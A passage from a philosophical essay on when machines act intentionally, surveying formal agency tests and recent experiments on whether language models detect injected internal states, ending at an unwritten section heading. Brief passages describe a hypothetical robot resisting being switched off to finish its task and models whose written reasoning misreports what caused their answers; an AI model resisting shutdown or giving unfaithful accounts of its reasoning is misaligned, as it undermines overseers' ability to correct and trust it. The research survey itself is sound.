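In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds typed conversations by looking up its replies. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of a certain length. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. A judge couldn't tell the machine from an intelligent person, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because the intelligence it displayed belonged to its programmers.

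A hypothetical kitchen robot could work the same way, using a table that pairs every possible history of sensor readings with a motor command. It would throw away chipped cups exactly as a planning robot would, but without comparing options or storing a plan. A causal theorist would presumably say that it doesn't throw them away on purpose, because nothing in it plays the role of a desire to get rid of them. On the behaviour-only view, it acts as intentionally as the planning robot does.

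Dennett argued that such a machine is impossible in practice. Suppose a judge could sensibly type any of 1,000 sentences at each of 30 turns. The table would need entries for 1,000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰ sequences, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real system has to build its replies from a much smaller stock of parts, so good conversation is strong evidence of intelligent processing. Block had anticipated this reply. A merely possible machine was enough for his argument because he was asking what intelligence is, not how to detect it.

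I think both points hold. Dennett's reply explains why we can safely trust behaviour in ordinary life, but partly by appealing to what must lie behind the behaviour. It also rules out only absurdly large architectures, so it excludes neither the kitchen robot with a monitor for its own signals nor the one without, since both would be of ordinary size.

### Reading beliefs into a machine's states

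One way to make Dennett's idea precise is to ask whether a machine's internal states can be interpreted as beliefs. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) ask whether this interpretation is consistent with how the machine works, rather than whether it improves our predictions. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a problem in which an agent must act to earn rewards in a world whose state it can't see directly.

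Their machine has an internal state *m*. An input *i* moves it to a new state *m*′, and its output ω(*m*) depends only on its current state. To interpret the machine, we add three things:

- an imagined world with hidden states *h*, which the machine's outputs affect and which produces its inputs;
- a map ψ, which turns each machine state *m* into a belief ψ(*m*), meaning a probability for each hidden state;
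- a reward for each combination of hidden state and action, which represents the machine's goal.

The interpretation is consistent if the beliefs change as they should and the machine acts on them as well as possible. When input *i* takes the machine from *m* to *m*′, the new belief ψ(*m*′) must be what Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, gives for the old belief and the input. The output must also satisfy

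ω(*m*) = π\*(ψ(*m*))

where π\* is the rule that picks the action with the highest expected total reward for each belief, with later rewards counting for less.

Their example adapts a problem from a 1978 paper by Edward Sondik. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. The machine outputs action 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise.

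Suppose the number is 0, so that the machine counts as certain that the world is in state 2, and it outputs action 1. In the imagined world, this action leads from state 2 to either state with equal probability. Input 1 then has a probability of 1/5 in state 1 and 3/5 in state 2. If input 1 arrives, Bayes' rule gives state 1 a probability of

(½ × 1/5) / (½ × 1/5 + ½ × 3/5) = 0.25

In this range, input 1 makes the machine replace *m* with 15/(6*m* + 20) − ½ rather than carry out this calculation. When *m* is 0, the result is also 0.25, which is above 0.1188, so the machine outputs action 2.

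The imagined world doesn't have to resemble the real one, because Biehl and Virgo require an agent's beliefs to be consistent but not necessarily true. The machine never receives the rewards. The number in the example is about the world, and nothing in the machine classes it as a belief, so a machine can pass this test without representing its own states or interpreting itself.

### Leaving out the inside

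McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, drop internal states. They describe a system as a "transducer", which gives a probability for each possible output. After producing an output and receiving an input, it becomes a new transducer, with new probabilities for the next output. Machines that would behave alike under every sequence of inputs are the same transducer, so we can't use this mathematics to distinguish the planning robot from the robot with the table.

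They write π for the system's behaviour, or policy, and couple it to a "teleo-environment", ε, an imagined world that receives the system's actions and returns sensor readings. At each step, ε also produces a signal that the system doesn't receive, ⊤ for success or ⊥ for no success. The policy π is optimal for ε if no other policy makes ⊤ more likely to occur at least once. If π is optimal, we may interpret the system as having the beliefs and the goal that ε represents.

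McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) explain in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that every system has at least one interpretation in terms of beliefs and goals, though it may be trivial. For example, if the system succeeds whatever it does, every policy is optimal.

A policy is the *only* optimal one for some teleo-environment exactly when it is deterministic. For any deterministic policy, there is a teleo-environment in which any departure from the policy makes success impossible. A doorstop's policy, for example, is uniquely optimal where success depends on never moving. A policy that chooses at random can't be uniquely optimal, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies, and if the mixture is optimal, so is each of them.

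If being an agent only means acting optimally for some goal and some beliefs, then everything is an agent, and agents' behaviour has no special feature that an observer could test for. McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'".

Their framework also shows how hard it is to separate beliefs from goals. Suppose an agent takes two steps and only cares about succeeding once. If the first step succeeds, which happens 90% of the time, the agent ends up in room X. If it fails, the agent ends up in room Y. The agent can't tell the rooms apart, and to succeed on the second step it must do A in room X and B in room Y. It should always do B, because if it is in room X it has already succeeded. An observer who saw it choose B every time, but didn't know its goal, might conclude that it was sure it was in room Y.

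McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out an important part of Dennett's view, that the intentional stance is much more useful for some systems than for others. Their account also can't distinguish believing that a jar contains seven biscuits from believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. This is a serious gap for a theory of intentional action, because whether someone did something intentionally can depend on how we describe what they did.

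### Choosing the better description

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already proposed a way to compare interpretations. They asked whether a system's behaviour is more probable if it is a "device", which follows rules for responding to inputs, or an "agent", which pursues a goal. Let *x* be the inputs and *y* the outputs seen so far. Let M_d(*y*|*x*) be the average probability that the device hypotheses give to those outputs, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand, and let M_g(*y*|*x*) be the same for the agent hypotheses. If agents and devices start out equally likely, then

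P(agent | *x*, *y*) = M_g(*y*|*x*) / (M_d(*y*|*x*) + M_g(*y*|*x*))

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent wanted to reach one of the balloons, while a device responded only to its last move and whatever was in front of it. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower score means a better explanation.

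| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device (probability 0.92) |

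For the straight route, the scores differ by 6.85, so the route was about 940 (e^6.85) times as probable under the agent hypotheses as under the device hypotheses. The method also allows for mistakes, since the triangle still counted as an agent when it took nearly twice as many steps as it needed.

This offers a way to deal with the robot's heat reflex. "It opens its gripper when the sensor gets too hot" is at least as simple as "it wants not to overheat", so attributing a desire to the robot adds nothing. Orseau and colleagues similarly regard a thermostat as a borderline case, because descriptions of it with and without a desire are about equally simple.

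But the method compares descriptions, not architectures. One of their examples is the policy network in AlphaGo, a Go-playing program. The network is entirely reactive and can play well without searching through future moves, yet "it wants to win" describes its play much more briefly than a list of its numerical weights. By the same reasoning, Block's table would probably count as an agent, because describing it as a device would mean listing its entries.

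The verdict also depends on which goals the observer allows. Running in circles looked mechanical partly because only the four balloons counted as goals. If "keep running in circles" had counted too, the agent hypotheses would have done much better. The 2025 paper by McGregor and colleagues questions whether this kind of test can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle. I think the test is still useful if we take it to measure how much an observer gains by ascribing ordinary goals.

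### What if the world worked differently?

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to stopping the water. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that a test based only on what a system actually does may wrongly count the rock as an agent. They propose that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently, so the rock doesn't qualify, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

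They imagine a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can try to go left or right, but because of ice it goes the way it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse tries to go left, its chance is 0.30. If an experimenter changes *q* to 0.1, these figures swap. A mouse that has learned of the change over repeated trials should then go left. Kenton and colleagues can work out from many experiments like this which variable is a decision and which outcome it serves, without assuming either in advance.

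Experiments on animals already use this logic. Rats pass a test of this kind if they press a lever less when it stops producing food. A thermostat that has already been built fails, because it would go on switching the heater as before even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do that, so Kenton and colleagues count as an agent the thermostat together with the process that created it. Similarly, a program trained by reward generally isn't an agent by their definition once training has stopped, though the training process is.

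This test excludes the rock but not every deviant causal chain. Davidson's climber realised that loosening his hold would rid him of the other man's weight, and the thought unnerved him so much that he let go. If he had known that letting go wouldn't rid him of the weight, he might not have been unnerved, and his hand would have stayed closed. His movement therefore depended on what he believed its consequences would be, even though he didn't let go on purpose. More varied experiments could distinguish this movement from an intentional one. If pulling a lever had been the only way to get rid of the weight, someone who intended to get rid of it would have pulled the lever, but fear wouldn't have made the climber's hand pull it.

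A large enough table would pass these experiments too. It has an entry for every history of sensor readings, including those in which the cheese moved, and those entries can specify the same action an adaptable mouse would take.

### What an agent means to bring about

A system may adapt to its circumstances and still produce effects it doesn't aim at. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) try to separate intended outcomes from side effects. Under their first definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome if it would have found some alternative action just as good as what it actually did, had that alternative been certain to produce the same outcome.

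Suppose a man burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy his neighbour's car. He intended to get the money, because if he were sure to get it anyway, he would be just as happy to leave the garage standing. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire even if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway.

The definition also covers steps towards a goal. A robot that has to fetch coffee may resist anyone who tries to switch it off first. If it were sure to stay on anyway, it would not need to resist, so under the definition it intends to stay on.

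The first definition fails when someone has several reasons and none is enough alone. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax. If giving brought only one of these benefits, she would keep her money. She intends to get the tax reduction, but guaranteeing it without the gift wouldn't make keeping her money just as good. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would make the alternative just as good, and require that no smaller part of the set would do so. Alice also gets the charity's newsletter, but it isn't in the set, because the three benefits are enough without it.

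Their final version also specifies the circumstances in which an agent intends an outcome. A spy who directs submarines to a minefield intends them to go east if the mines are in the east, and west if the mines are in the west. If his signal doesn't arrive and a submarine happens to go to the minefield anyway, he didn't intentionally cause that.

One can apply the definition to the agent's own picture of the world or to its observed behaviour. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent is "robustly optimal" and adapts its behaviour only to gain utility. They use the behavioural version to infer the intentions of trained programs and language models. But few real agents remain optimal however their circumstances change, so an observer can be wrong about what an agent intended.

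Ward and colleagues distinguish their notion from intentional action, and their example of Louis shows why this matters. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, gets so nervous that he loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. They say that he didn't intend this because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. But suppose he had recognised his uncle, and the sight had made him lose control. He would have wanted his uncle dead and known who was in front of the car, but he still wouldn't have killed him on purpose. The definition can only be used to work out what an action was for once we assume the agent chose it, so it can't settle whether a movement was a choice.

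### Five measures

In *The structure of intentional action* (2026), Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts tried to detect intentional action itself from records of actions and events alone, without assuming a goal. They drew on neuroscience to choose five features and gave each a measure from information theory, where a bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

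**Conflict** is high when an agent could easily have done something else. They measure it by conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the next action that remains once we know the current events:

H(A|E) = −Σ p(*a*, *e*) log₂ p(*a*|*e*)

Here A is the next action and E is the current events. The sum is over every combination of an action *a* and events *e*, where p(*a*, *e*) is the probability that they occur together and p(*a*|*e*) is the probability of the action given the events.

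**Control** is the ability to carry on despite distractions. For an action α and an event *e*, the measure uses

i(α; *e*) = log₂ [p(α|*e*) / p(α)]

This value is negative when the event made the action less likely. Suppose a woman keeps walking to work 90% of the time, but only 45% of the time when she sees a banknote on the ground. If she sees one and keeps walking, the value is log₂(0.45/0.9) = −1, which counts as 1 bit of resistance to distraction. The full measure adds up these bits over all the events that made her action less likely.

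**Memory** is how much information an agent's past actions carry about its next one. A planner should score highly, because each step of a plan makes the next more predictable.

**Endogeny** means that no single event triggers the action. Once we know the agent's previous action, each event by itself should add almost no information about what the agent does next.

**Pattern complexity** is information that events carry only in combination. Suppose a robot acts when exactly one of two lamps is lit, and each lamp is lit half the time, independently of the other. Knowing the state of one lamp doesn't help us predict whether the robot will act, but knowing both lets us predict it with certainty. The pair therefore carries 1 bit of information that neither lamp carries alone.

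Now consider an agent that chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, whatever is happening around it. Each action has a probability of ½ given any events, so its conflict is

−(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = −(−½ − ½) = 1 bit

This is the highest possible value for two actions, but the agent has no intention behind either. Pandžić and colleagues use a die to make the same point, and deny that any of the five features is sufficient on its own. They allow an exception for someone who throws the die because she wants to be surprised, but then she intends the surprise.

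The coin-tosser scores poorly on most of the other measures. No event makes its actions less likely, so it shows no control. Its past tosses don't help predict the next one, and neither does any combination of events, so its memory and complexity are both 0. But it meets the condition for endogeny, since no single event predicts what it will do. Pandžić and colleagues expect random agents to score low on endogeny, so either that prediction or the formula needs revising.

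The conflict measure does not distinguish behaviour that is predictable because the agent has a good reason for it from behaviour that is predictable because it is a reflex. A driver who always brakes when a child runs into the road does so on purpose, but these occasions add nothing to her score because there is no uncertainty about what she will do.

Four of the measures also describe patterns over many actions, and only control concerns a particular one. Those four might show that a robot usually behaves like an intentional agent without showing whether it dropped a particular cup on purpose. Pandžić and colleagues treat intention as a matter of degree and say they haven't yet tested their proposal, so their comparison of random, reflex-driven and planning agents lists only the results they expect.

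### Same behaviour, different robots

Despite these difficulties, an experimenter can collect strong behavioural evidence that a system is directed at some outcome by moving the goal, blocking the usual route and changing what each action does. The evidence is strongest when the system finds new means that nobody built in for the purpose.

Such experiments can even reveal what an agent has learned about its surroundings. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) describes simulations in which an observer can see a doctor's treatments but not the patients' diseases. The observer sees how the treatments change when, for example, someone cures one disease throughout the population. From these changes the observer can work out how often the diseases occur together and which causes which. The result is exact if the doctor always chooses the best treatment. Even when the doctor made fairly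 large mistakes, the observer usually identified the causal structure correctly.

So an agent that copes well with many changes must carry information about how its world works. But we can't tell from the doctor's treatments whether this information takes the form of a diagram, a set of rules or a habit for each kind of patient. We also can't tell whether she classes anything as her own decision.

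The same is true of the two kitchen robots, one with a monitor for its own signals and one without. As long as their wiring works, they may do the same things with every cup, and all these methods would give them the same goals and score. Shorting the cable might make them behave differently, but a robot with a wired-in response to that fault could recover just as well without classifying anything. An engineer would have to open the casing to find out which robot interprets its own signals.

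## Do language models detect and interpret their own internal states?

Language models are easier to inspect than animals because an engineer can read every number in a model, change some of them while it runs, and ask it whether it noticed anything. Researchers did this repeatedly in 2025 and 2026 and found that some large models can sometimes detect some of these changes. Much less of their work addresses whether a model can tell its own decisions from other internal events, which the self-interpretation account requires.

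### What counts as an internal event

A large language model continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model passes a long list of numbers, called a vector, through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it, drawing on what the model computed for earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and starts again.

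To make an agent, engineers wrap the model in code that *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls a "harness". The harness writes the prompt, reads the model's answer, runs any tool the answer calls for, and puts the result into the next prompt. If the kitchen robot had a language model as its planner, the harness would open the gripper whenever the model wrote a "release" command.

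An internal event in a language model is a change in these vectors, which researchers call activations. A sentence the model has already written is not an internal event, because anyone can read it. The model can learn something about itself by rereading its words, but an outsider can also learn about the model by reading them.

### Planting a thought

We learn little by simply asking a model about its thoughts, because it learned to write from text in which people describe theirs. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by creating the internal events himself, so that he knew what a correct answer would be. He tested several of Anthropic's Claude models like this:

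1. He recorded a model's activations just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average for other words. The difference is a vector, *v*, that represents bread.
2. He told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.
3. On some trials, he added the vector at one layer while the model read the question and wrote its answer. This changed the activation *h* to *h* + α*v*, where α is the strength of the injection.

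*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses the same test, worded so that the researcher tells the model that half the trials will contain an injection.

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model answered coherently, claimed to detect a thought, and named the right concept. It also had to claim this before mentioning the concept. Otherwise it might have written about bread, for example, and then inferred from its own text that something was wrong.

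Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the most effective injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. The released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. That result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of 1%, but a 20% success rate is well above that.

Lindsey tested whether an injection just makes the model more likely to say yes. He injected concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and the model didn't say yes more often. He also tested whether the model claimed to detect a thought because that gave it a chance to talk about the injected concept, such as bread. When he invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still detected 18% of injections.

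The model failed most trials. In one, after an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections could make it talk about the concept and ignore the question. Lindsey also told the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers given during injections suggested that it had detected them.

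Lindsey warns that the ability is unreliable, that injections are unlike anything that happens in normal use, and that the mechanism may be shallow. Successful answers often included details about how the thought felt, which the experiment couldn't check and the model may have made up. He ran the tests before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better or worse.

### Detecting that something happened

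In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts on two of the largest open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%. Neither gave a false alarm, though there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. These figures leave out incoherent answers and count a detection even if the model named the wrong concept, so they aren't comparable with Lindsey's 20%.

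The models were much worse at identifying what the researchers had injected. Even at the best layers, Qwen named the right concept only 13.9% of the time and Llama 12.9%. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 (74.8%) were "apple". If Qwen could partly identify the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have resembled that concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened and then guess what it was.

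A second experiment supports this. The model normally replies "Ok" to the test's instructions, but Lederman and Mahowald replaced this reply with the concept they were about to inject, such as "Bread". This hint raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points, and its detection rate by at most 11.4. If detecting an injection and identifying it were the same process, the hint should have improved both rates about equally.

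The controls also show that an injection can easily produce a false yes. At many layers, the models said yes about as often when asked whether a *different* model had received an injection. Even at one of the better layers, with a strong injection, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that layer, it said yes to the original question more often than to any of these control questions, so some of the detection seems real, but the raw rates exaggerate it.

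The wording of the prompt also affects the results. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injected concepts only while the model processed the first turn of the conversation, then asked about the injection after it had ended. It still found signs of detection in both Llama-70B and the smaller Qwen-32B. But giving Llama-70B a document with relevant information about introspection reduced its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, whereas a similar document had helped Qwen-32B.

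A kitchen robot with this ability would have a monitor that sometimes reported that something odd had happened but couldn't tell a short circuit from a reflex. It might not even be able to tell whether the event was internal. According to Ferrara, whose experiments come next, Singh and colleagues found that models can't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a change to the text they are reading.

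### Models that report nothing

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) found no such ability in eight smaller models with 0.5 billion to 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). He gave each model a question from a standard test, altered part of its computation, and asked whether anything had changed. He compared the answers with those from sham trials, in which he altered nothing.

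He scored the models by how well their answers separated the two kinds of trial:

AUROC = P(*g*_real > *g*_sham) + ½ P(*g*_real = *g*_sham)

Here *g* is how strongly an answer indicates a change. Perfect detection gives an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A model that always answers yes "detects" every change, but every trial gets the same *g*, so its AUROC is also 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5. Over 11,216 pairs of trials, the models' combined AUROC was about 0.5007.

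The models' activations still contained information about the interventions. Ferrara trained a simple classifier on the activations of two models, and it detected whether he had intervened with 95.8% accuracy in one and 75.0% in the other. He also trained a version of one model on 800 examples to report such changes, and that version then classified 100 new interventions and 100 sham trials without error. So a designer can add a working monitor to a model that lacks one, much as the engineers could add one to the kitchen robot.

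One untrained model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but it was less confident in that answer after a real change (AUROC 0.647). This doesn't show that the model had registered the change, because a disturbance can lower confidence directly, just as a fever can make someone's voice shaky without the person knowing that he is ill. Ferrara calls this "first-order leakage" and distinguishes it from "second-order access", in which one part of the computation reads the state of another, so that the report represents the change as well as resulting from it.

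It isn't clear why Ferrara's results differ from Lindsey's. Ferrara used much smaller models, but he also changed them in different ways, and most of his changes didn't correspond to a concept that a model could name. His results show that a model can talk fluently about its own processing without any access to the change it is asked about, but they don't refute the findings about larger models.

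### What a model can put into words

Researchers at Anthropic led by Gurnee studied which internal states a model is able to report. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they introduce a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

J_ℓ = E[∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*]

This is the average effect that a small change in the activation for token *t* at that layer has on the last layer, for the same token or any later one. They average over 1,000 texts so the result reflects what the model is generally able to say rather than what it is about to say in one context. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and converting the result into word scores gives a ranked list of words that the model is ready to use. In one example, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave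 that answer. When they replaced the soccer component with one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby".

Gurnee and colleagues call the part of the activations that the lens picks out the J-space. It typically holds about 25 words at once and accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the activations. To check that it matters for reports, they split each concept's vector into the part inside the J-space and the part outside. Swapping the inside part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials, while swapping the much larger outside part did so on only 5%. This might help explain Ferrara's results, if his changes mostly fell outside the part that his models could put into words.

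They also ran a version of Lindsey's test in which they started the model's answer for it with a claim to have detected a thought. The model then named the injected concept on most trials. This shows that the model could say what was in its J-space, but not that it could tell whether anyone had put it there.

The J-space also affects what the model does, but only for some tasks. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The swap made the model's report wrong and affected its reasoning, but not its more automatic writing. Similarly, people can follow a moving target with their hands before they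 can report that it moved.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information available to consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss this comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* The self-interpretation account doesn't depend on whether the comparison holds. But most of what these experiments find in the J-space doesn't classify the model's own states. For example, "Spanish" describes the passage, and "soccer" refers to a sport.

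### Does written reasoning describe the computation?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people often read it to find out why a model did something. The written steps can help produce an answer without accurately describing how the model reached it, so their usefulness and their accuracy need separate evidence.

There is good evidence that writing out intermediate steps helps. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space by removing its ten strongest words at each token. In the strongest version of this test, the model failed almost all questions that required working out an unstated intermediate fact. It did much better on school mathematics problems when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. The researchers attribute this to the written working, which can hold intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to keep in the J-space.

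The steps are less trustworthy as a description of what caused the model's behaviour. Ferrara cites two studies in which written reasoning systematically misreported those causes. *Latent Introspection* also cites work from 2023 in which models made up explanations for answers that a bias in the prompt had produced. For example, the layout of a multiple-choice test might push a model towards option A, but its explanation might discuss only that option's merits, giving a reader no reason to suspect the layout.

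A model's written reasoning can also contain information that its final answer leaves out. Ferrara cites a study that found this in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, on politically sensitive subjects. Reading the reasoning would be useful in such a case, even if it gave an incomplete picture of the underlying computation.

Researchers can sometimes check a model's explanation of its reasoning against its activations. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. If the model had said that it added the first two numbers, doubled the result and added seven, it would have described its computation correctly. Researchers don't have such a clear record for most of what a model does.

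### Imitating people who introspect

A sceptic can explain many self-reports without supposing that the model has examined anything. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Its description included jotting down phrases, picturing a herd on the savanna, and reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini couldn't have read anything aloud, and Comșa and Shanahan conclude that it was mimicking the way human writers talk about their work.

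They think a different example does count as a minimal form of introspection. A model's "temperature" is a setting that controls how random its choice of words is, and the model has no way to look it up. They set Gemini's temperature low and asked it to estimate whether the setting was high or low. Gemini's response was that its recent answers had been consistent and unsurprising, so the temperature was probably low. On their definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. Here the temperature affected the text Gemini had produced, which in turn affected its estimate.

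Gemini's correct estimate that its temperature was low is weak evidence that it can detect the setting, because when given the same prompt at a high temperature, it denied having one. A model that always guessed "low" would have done as well. Lindsey's definition would also exclude the example, since he requires the link between state and report to be internal, and anyone could have made the same estimate from Gemini's text.

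The self-interpretation account doesn't depend on Lindsey's view. The kitchen robot's monitor infers what happened from evidence, much as Peter Carruthers thinks people learn about their own decisions. A bigger problem for the strong version of the account is that Gemini could estimate its sampling temperature only from words it had already written, so the estimate came too late to influence them.

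Other researchers have tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. Some found that models predicted their own answers better than other models did, even when those models had been trained on the same facts, and inferred that models have special access to themselves. But according to *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), the result could come from other differences between the models. Even a model that predicts itself well isn't necessarily examining its current state, just as someone can know that she always orders soup without noticing that she is hungry.

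Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that even accurate reports with the right internal causes would not show self-awareness in his sense. He accepts that a model's states can influence what it says about them. But he thinks that someone can make a commitment only by taking part in a practice where others can challenge them and hold them to it, and that no experiment on a model alone could show that it does so. Taking part in such a practice may be a reasonable condition for being responsible for what one says. It is too strict a condition for acting intentionally, because a cat can stalk a bird intentionally without taking part in one.

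For the self-interpretation account, the more serious objection is that detecting a change is different from recognising a decision. A model that correctly reports an injected thought has classed an internal event as *foreign*, much as the robot's monitor classes a short circuit as a fault. But the monitor also has to class the planner's signal as the robot's own decision, and none of the detection experiments tests whether a model can do the same.

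### "Did you mean to say that?"

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer. Users can write part of Claude's reply for it, which is called prefilling. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and prefilled the reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Opus 4.1 usually said it was an accident.

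The model could have worked this out by rereading the conversation, because "bread" is an odd response to a sentence unrelated to food. In other trials, Lindsey injected the concept of bread while the model was reading the sentence, before the prefilled reply. The model then more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for having thought of it. Injecting an unrelated concept did not fully account for this effect, and injecting bread after the reply did not produce it. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its activations before the word appeared, not just on how well the word fitted the text.

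This is the best evidence so far that a language model classifies its own outputs as intended or unintended. It also shows that the model can be wrong, since it accepted as intended a word that Lindsey had inserted. The kitchen robot's monitor makes the same mistake when the cable shorts just as a release is due, and students in Daniel Wegner's cursor experiment seem to have made a similar one.

But the model may only be classing the word as *expected*. Lindsey suggests that some part of the model compares the word with what it had earlier been likely to say. Someone can expect to sneeze without intending to, so a check on expectations doesn't always pick out intentions. The difference is smaller if, as David Velleman argues, an intention is an expectation that tends to make itself true, because a language model's predictions for its own reply normally determine what it writes. But a model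 can also predict a user's words, and those predictions don't produce them. To show that a model recognises its own decisions, researchers would need to find that it treats its own expected words differently from equally expected words written by someone else, even without labels showing who wrote them.

### Using the result

The injection and prefilling experiments provide some evidence that large models classify their internal events, though unreliably, and that they can misclassify them. Interpretation also requires models to use these classifications to control what they do next, and there is almost no evidence that they do. Opus 4.1 disowned "bread" in response to Lindsey's question. He suggests that the same check could help a model resist users who insert words into its responses, but his experiment tested only what the model said about the word.

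Gurnee and colleagues found signs that a model monitors itself without being asked to. They compared the model before and after it was trained to be an assistant. After this training, "BUT" appeared in its J-space when a prefilled reply went against its preferences, and "damn" appeared when it failed to suppress a forbidden thought. These look like error signals. Finding such a word shows that the model has registered something, but not that this changes its behaviour. To test that, a researcher would need to remove "damn" from the J-space and see whether the model then tried less hard to suppress the thought.

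They have stronger evidence that other contents of the J-space guide behaviour. In one test, the model chose between A and B after learning how its previous choice had turned out. Its J-space held words such as "repeat" or "switch", and swapping one for the other reversed the choice. But here the word seems to be the model's plan, not a judgement about it, much as the entry in the record kept by Blount's program is the program's commitment.

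The researchers also trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space. Removing these words from the J-space mostly undid the improvement. So what a model is ready to say about its conduct can affect that conduct. This resembles Velleman's idea that agents act in ways that fit their understanding of themselves, though being ready to mention honesty isn't the same as classifying a particular decision.

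Engineers could use the harness to supply part of what a language-model agent is missing. Because the harness assembles every prompt, it can record which commands the model wrote and which came from elsewhere. It could then prompt the agent to reverse any command that wasn't its own. But this record wouldn't catch a slip inside the model. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a model could write "release" when "hold" was far more probable, and the harness would correctly record that the command came from the model. To catch that mistake, the agent would have to compare the word with the activations that came before it, as Opus 4.1 seems to do when asked about "bread", and then close the gripper before the cup fell.

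## When is it right to say that an AI agent has goals or acts intentionally?

A company whose AI agent has caused damage will want to know what the agent was trying to do. If an engineer answers that it wanted to pass a test, she may be making any of three claims:

- The agent's behaviour was goal-directed: it tended to bring about a certain outcome, and the agent would have done something else if the outcome had required it.
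- The agent had an intention: it was set on doing something, then or later.
- The agent acted intentionally: it did a particular thing on purpose.

Having a goal, having an intention and doing something intentionally are different things. AlphaGo's policy network plays as if it wants to win but stores no plan, so its behaviour may be goal-directed without any intention in Bratman's sense. If an engineer stops an agent just after it settles on a plan, the agent had an intention but never acted on it. And an agent that sets out to email a customer but picks the wrong address emails a stranger unintentionally.

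### The break-in at Hugging Face

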